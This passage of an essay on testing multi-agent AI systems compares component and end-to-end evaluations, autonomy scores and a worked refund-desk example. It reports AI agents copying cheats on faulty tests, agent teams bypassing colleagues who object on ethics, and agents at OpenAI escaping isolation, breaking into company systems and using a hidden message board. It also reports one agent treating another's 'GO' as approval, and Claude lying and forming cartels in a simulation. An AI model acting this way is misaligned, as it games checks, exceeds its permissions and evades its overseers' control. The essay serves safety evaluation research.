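These figures all come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. An accepted cheat also increased cheating in the other OpenAI models that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

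Cheating isn't the same as autonomy, but one of the honest options was to stop and explain, which hands the problem back to a person. If an agent stops and explains when tested alone but copies a teammate's cheat in a group, the group finishes work that a person would otherwise have had to look at.

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so a component test would have rated it almost perfect. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat after this review went on to cheat. The rejected code stayed in the shared record, where the next agent could learn the cheat from it. The fault was in this rule for connecting the components, so a more accurate reviewer could hardly have helped.

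Vaid concludes that testing agents in isolation misses this behaviour. That is true of ordinary tests, but many of these experiments used a single live agent reading a record that Vaid had prepared. In one, Vaid merely told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would count as accepted, and 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 given an empty record and no such statement. A component test could have revealed much of the danger if the tester had known the connection rule and included it in the agent's instructions.

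It would have been harder to predict how far the cheating would spread. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' code, and planted one cheater in each network. Three rounds after the first agents could copy it, 30% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12% where they posted warnings. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. The effect evidently depends a lot on the task, and all the tasks were programming problems with the same kind of flaw.

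*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with organisations made up of copies of the same model. The copies had roles such as manager, cost analyst or programmer, and communicated by email or through a ticket system. The comparison used two software tasks and ten consulting briefs based on cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. In one brief, the task was to plan how to raise a regional bank's profits, a goal that a real lender had pursued through discriminatory lending.

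With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than the single agent on business goals but worse on ethics. For the briefs, ethics meant following principles that Anthropic has published for its models. The single agent's proposals scored 2.92 points higher on a seven-point ethics scale. Part of that gap came from refusals, which counted as perfectly ethical, but it was still 2.27 points without them. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also preferred the single agent's proposals on ethics.

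The messages between agents help explain the gap. When one agent objected to a plan, others stopped emailing it and continued with colleagues who cooperated. If a single agent had been doing the job, its refusal would have ended the work, but here it only removed one participant. Someone who had tested the model alone and found that it refused harmful work could easily have assumed that the organisation would refuse too. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making financial projections, also tended to contribute without considering ethics.

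Shen and colleagues then replaced Opus 4.1 with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The results below are on an ethics scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Gap with Opus 4.1 | Single agent's gain | Organisation's gain | Gap with Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting briefs | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Choosing which patients to treat for sepsis | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Recommending news articles | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

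A developer who tested only single agents would have seen a clear improvement in the news task and almost none in the other two. But the organisations improved most in the consulting briefs, by more than twice as much as they did in the news task. So the component test was misleading about where the upgrade helped, though it did help the organisations overall.

Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but neither performed well. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and GPT-5-mini often failed to send emails in the right format. Shen and colleagues claim only that models that behave well alone sometimes don't in a group, and the results support that.

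### A connection nobody had declared

In these experiments, the researchers decided which agents could communicate. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI decided this for themselves during a test of several models' hacking skills, although the company had meant most of them to work alone. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They used a hidden message board to share discoveries, divide the work and adopt each other's goals.

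*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) also describes a shared message board that OpenAI had not approved. The investigators spent a total of six days at the company trying to understand what the agents had done.

OpenAI had set up a component evaluation, but a score from such a test describes a single agent only if the agents are separate. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise that the agents were communicating. Repairs after the outage accidentally erased the board, and the agents rebuilt it within days.

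In one exchange that bears directly on human approval, an agent hesitated because it thought its next step was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. If that agent had been tested alone, its hesitation could have looked like a working safeguard, because no other agent would have been there to give it permission. Some agents refused to join in, and a few tried to stop the others.

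OpenAI ran the tests with weaker safeguards than its public products have, and without its monitors of the models' reasoning, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The incident therefore doesn't show how often agents would behave this way for customers. In a later evaluation, OpenAI found that adding the software and instructions from the public version of ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing a model without the software and safeguards of the finished product can make it look much more dangerous than that product is, whereas Vaid's agents looked safer alone than in a team.

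Anderson thinks the agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, tests of single agents could have given some warning, but they could not have shown what the group could do once its members pooled their discoveries.

In August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of group evaluation in system cards, the documents that companies usually publish with a new model to describe it and its safety tests. One was a set of basic tests of what groups of agents can do, in the card for Claude Opus 5. The other was Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents compete to make money. Cards published since then may include more.

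In Vending Bench Arena, Claude behaved in ways that a test without competitors might have missed. After Anthropic gave it new training to resist hostile agents, Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to that training and to some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left both out of Opus 4.8's training.

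### What a single agent's score can predict

Knowing how a component performs can still help predict how a group will perform. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team. In one kind, a coordinator directed the other agents, and in another, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers.

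The best structure depended heavily on the task. Teams with a coordinator raised the average success rate in financial analysis from 35% to 63%, because several agents could research different parts of a question at once. In a planning game where each step depended on the last, teams of separate agents cut success from 57% to 17%.

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts success from features such as the model's general ability, the number of tools and how well a single agent does the task. On combinations left out of the fitting, the formula picked the best of the five structures 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. But it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates, and it predicted the actual rate poorly on unfamiliar kinds of task. A shop could reasonably use such a formula to choose a structure for familiar work, but not to forecast how many refund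 decisions a new desk would get right.

A version of the formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36% of the variation, nearly as much as the full formula, which also used measurements from running the teams. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents rarely help when one agent can already complete more than about 45% of the tasks. This rule held in 15 of 16 further comparisons, so testing one agent alone can sometimes show that building a team isn't worthwhile.

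These results are good evidence that a pipeline's capability can be partly inferred from its parts. They don't extend to autonomy, because the formula doesn't include who must approve an action. It therefore can't be used to distinguish the refund desk with a threshold from the one where a clerk clicks to approve.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic tried to measure autonomy in use by examining millions of interactions with its models, including Claude Code sessions. The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reposts the study, which contrasts its approach with that of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR rates the difficulty of tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a person, and its figure was about five hours. Anthropic instead measured when Claude paused and when users interrupted it. It concluded that neither kind of measurement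 is enough by itself, but that users appeared to give models less freedom than the models could handle.

The same product ran with very different amounts of supervision. According to a summary on jc-aiwiki, new users let Claude Code approve its own actions about 20% of the time, and experienced users more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, at a rate of about 9%, compared with 5% for people who had used it only about ten times. They seem to have supervised it more loosely instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they stepped in more when something seemed unusual.

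A component test could not have predicted those habits, and they changed without any change to the product. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, though the typical stretch lasted 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases, so an assessor who retested only after each release would have missed some of it. The figures are also dated, because at the time Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default.

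*Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) proposes an autonomy score that a company could calculate continuously from a system's logs. It combines the initiative rate, *IR*, which is the share of tasks that the system created for itself, with the consultation rate, *CR*, which is the share for which it consulted someone or something else. The score is *w*₁*IR* + *w*₂(1 − *CR*), where the company chooses weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that add up to 1.

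One experiment used a simulated beer supply chain in which language models ran a factory, a distributor, a wholesaler and a retailer. Only the instructions about when to involve a user varied, from leaving every decision to the user to working fully independently. Across 240 runs, autonomy scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.97. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor but higher costs for the retailer, and showed no clear relationship with costs for the factory or wholesaler. This supports treating autonomy and capability as separate.

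The score is useful because it records what a system did, but it isn't a good measure of how much people decide. The simulated user approved every request, so asking could never change an outcome, but an agent that asked about every order would still have scored lower than one that asked about none. Trumpler and colleagues also count consultations with other programs, so a refund desk could lower its score by having one model ask another for approval.

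The other difficulty is that initiative is closer to agency than to autonomy. Suppose both weights are 0.5. The refund desk with a threshold creates none of its own tasks and consults nobody, so it scores 0.5. A research assistant that creates 80% of its own tasks and asks a person about half of them scores 0.4 + 0.25, or 0.65. It scores higher than the desk even though people have more say in its work. A company interested only in human decisions could set *w*₁ to zero and count only consultations with people. The score would then be one minus review coverage, and the company would still have to measure responsiveness.

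### An end-to-end test of the refund desk

An end-to-end evaluation of the refund desk could measure both coverage and responsiveness. The shop would run most of it on a copy of the desk with the real clerk and the usual workload, but with a payment tool that sends money to a dummy account.

The assessor first lists the connection rules and permissions. She should take these from the running software, because the design documents may describe a clerk's approval that has since been removed. From the list she can calculate the closure, meaning every route the rules allow, and check whether any route to a payment avoids the clerk. She then compares the list with records of which programs actually exchanged data, to find connections that nobody declared.

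Next, the desk logs every outcome for a month, including whether a person opened the case before the outcome took effect. The share of outcomes where someone did is the review coverage. The log should separate payments from refusals, because a clerk who checks only payments leaves every refusal to the software.

To measure responsiveness, the assessor takes 200 claims of the kind the clerk normally reviews and randomly attaches a recommendation to pay to half and a recommendation to refuse to the other half. If the clerk pays 90 of the first 100 and 15 of the second, responsiveness is 25%, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If coverage is 20%, the clerk's judgement determines the outcome of between 3% and 7% of all cases. With only 20 claims in each half, the margin would be about 20 points, too wide to be much use.

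No customer should lose a refund because of this test. The shop can use claims it has already settled, or hold every outcome until somebody has checked it. The clerk should know that the shop runs such tests but not which claims are tests. She may still read more carefully for a few weeks after hearing about them, so the first results will probably be better than the desk's usual performance.

The assessor also plants errors at the start of the pipeline. She might send in 50 false claims, such as letters with a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle, and follow each one to its outcome.

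| What happens to the 50 false claims | Claims |
|---|---|
| The scorer rates them below 0.8, and the desk refuses them | 30 |
| The clerk reviews them and stops them | 3 |
| The clerk reviews them and lets them through | 1 |
| The desk pays them without review | 16 |

Separate tests would show that the scorer catches 60% of false claims and the clerk catches 75% of those she sees. They would not show that she reviews only a fifth of the claims that pass the scorer. Because of this, the desk pays 17 of the 50 false claims, rather than the 5 (50 × 0.4 × 0.25) expected if she reviewed every claim that passed. A test of the whole desk should also include genuine claims with a garbled order number, because otherwise a desk that refused every claim would get a perfect score.

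The clerk then answers nothing for one day. If claims wait until she returns, they can't be paid without her approval, but if they pay out after an hour, her approval is optional, whatever the procedure manual says. The assessor should also send three days' worth of claims in one morning, because some systems release cases automatically when a queue gets too long.

Finally, the shop repeats the relevant parts of the test after any change. The uneven effects of the upgrade to Opus 4.5 suggest that replacing the scoring model calls for new planted errors. A new threshold changes how many claims reach the clerk, so the shop needs to measure coverage again, and probably responsiveness. Suppliers can also make changes. When Anthropic made its automated check the default, a company on an affected plan could have seen its review coverage fall without changing its own code. A small monthly test,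 perhaps with ten planted claims, would help detect unannounced changes in the clerk's habits.

Even a thorough test is weak evidence about rare events. If none of 300 test claims is paid without a required approval, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 120 payments a year for a desk that handles 12,000 claims. Examining one component, the payment service, and showing that it rejects every request without an approval would give much stronger evidence.

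### What component tests do better

Testing components also takes far less work. If the shop is considering three products for each of its four components, it can test the 12 products separately, whereas testing every combination end to end would mean testing 81 desks. A vendor can also test its scorer once and share the results with 500 shops. An end-to-end result applies only to the shop where the test was run, because each shop has its own clerk, rules and customers.

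Testing whole systems was expensive for Kim and colleagues. A single agent took about 7 turns to do a task, while the most elaborate kind of team took 44. Two of their six sets of tasks cost so much to run that they used only 20 tasks for each combination, so each result had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A cheap component test with 1,000 cases may measure something narrower more reliably.

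Component tests also help locate faults. The shop knows that 17 of the 50 planted claims got through, but it can't tell from that total what to fix. If the assessor knows how well each part performs, he can calculate the effect of each improvement. If the clerk caught every false claim she saw, the desk would still pay 16. If she reviewed 60% of payments instead of 20%, it would pay 11. If the scorer caught 80% of false claims instead of 60%, the desk would pay about 8, so replacing the scorer may be the best use of the money.

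Testing a whole system can also be dangerous if its effects are real. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. Stronger isolation makes such tests safer but less like actual use. The refund desk's dummy account involves the same tradeoff, since a clerk who discovers that no money is moving may stop caring about mistakes.

The shop can reduce these costs by testing in stages. It can screen the 12 products separately, rule out any combination whose connection rules let a payment bypass the clerk, and run the full test only on the desk it intends to use. It can then check the full test against a prediction based on the component results and the list of rules. For the 50 false claims, it would predict 17 payments from the scorer's 60%, the clerk's 75% and a coverage of 20%. If the full test had produced 30, the assessor would know that some rule or interaction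 was missing from her list.
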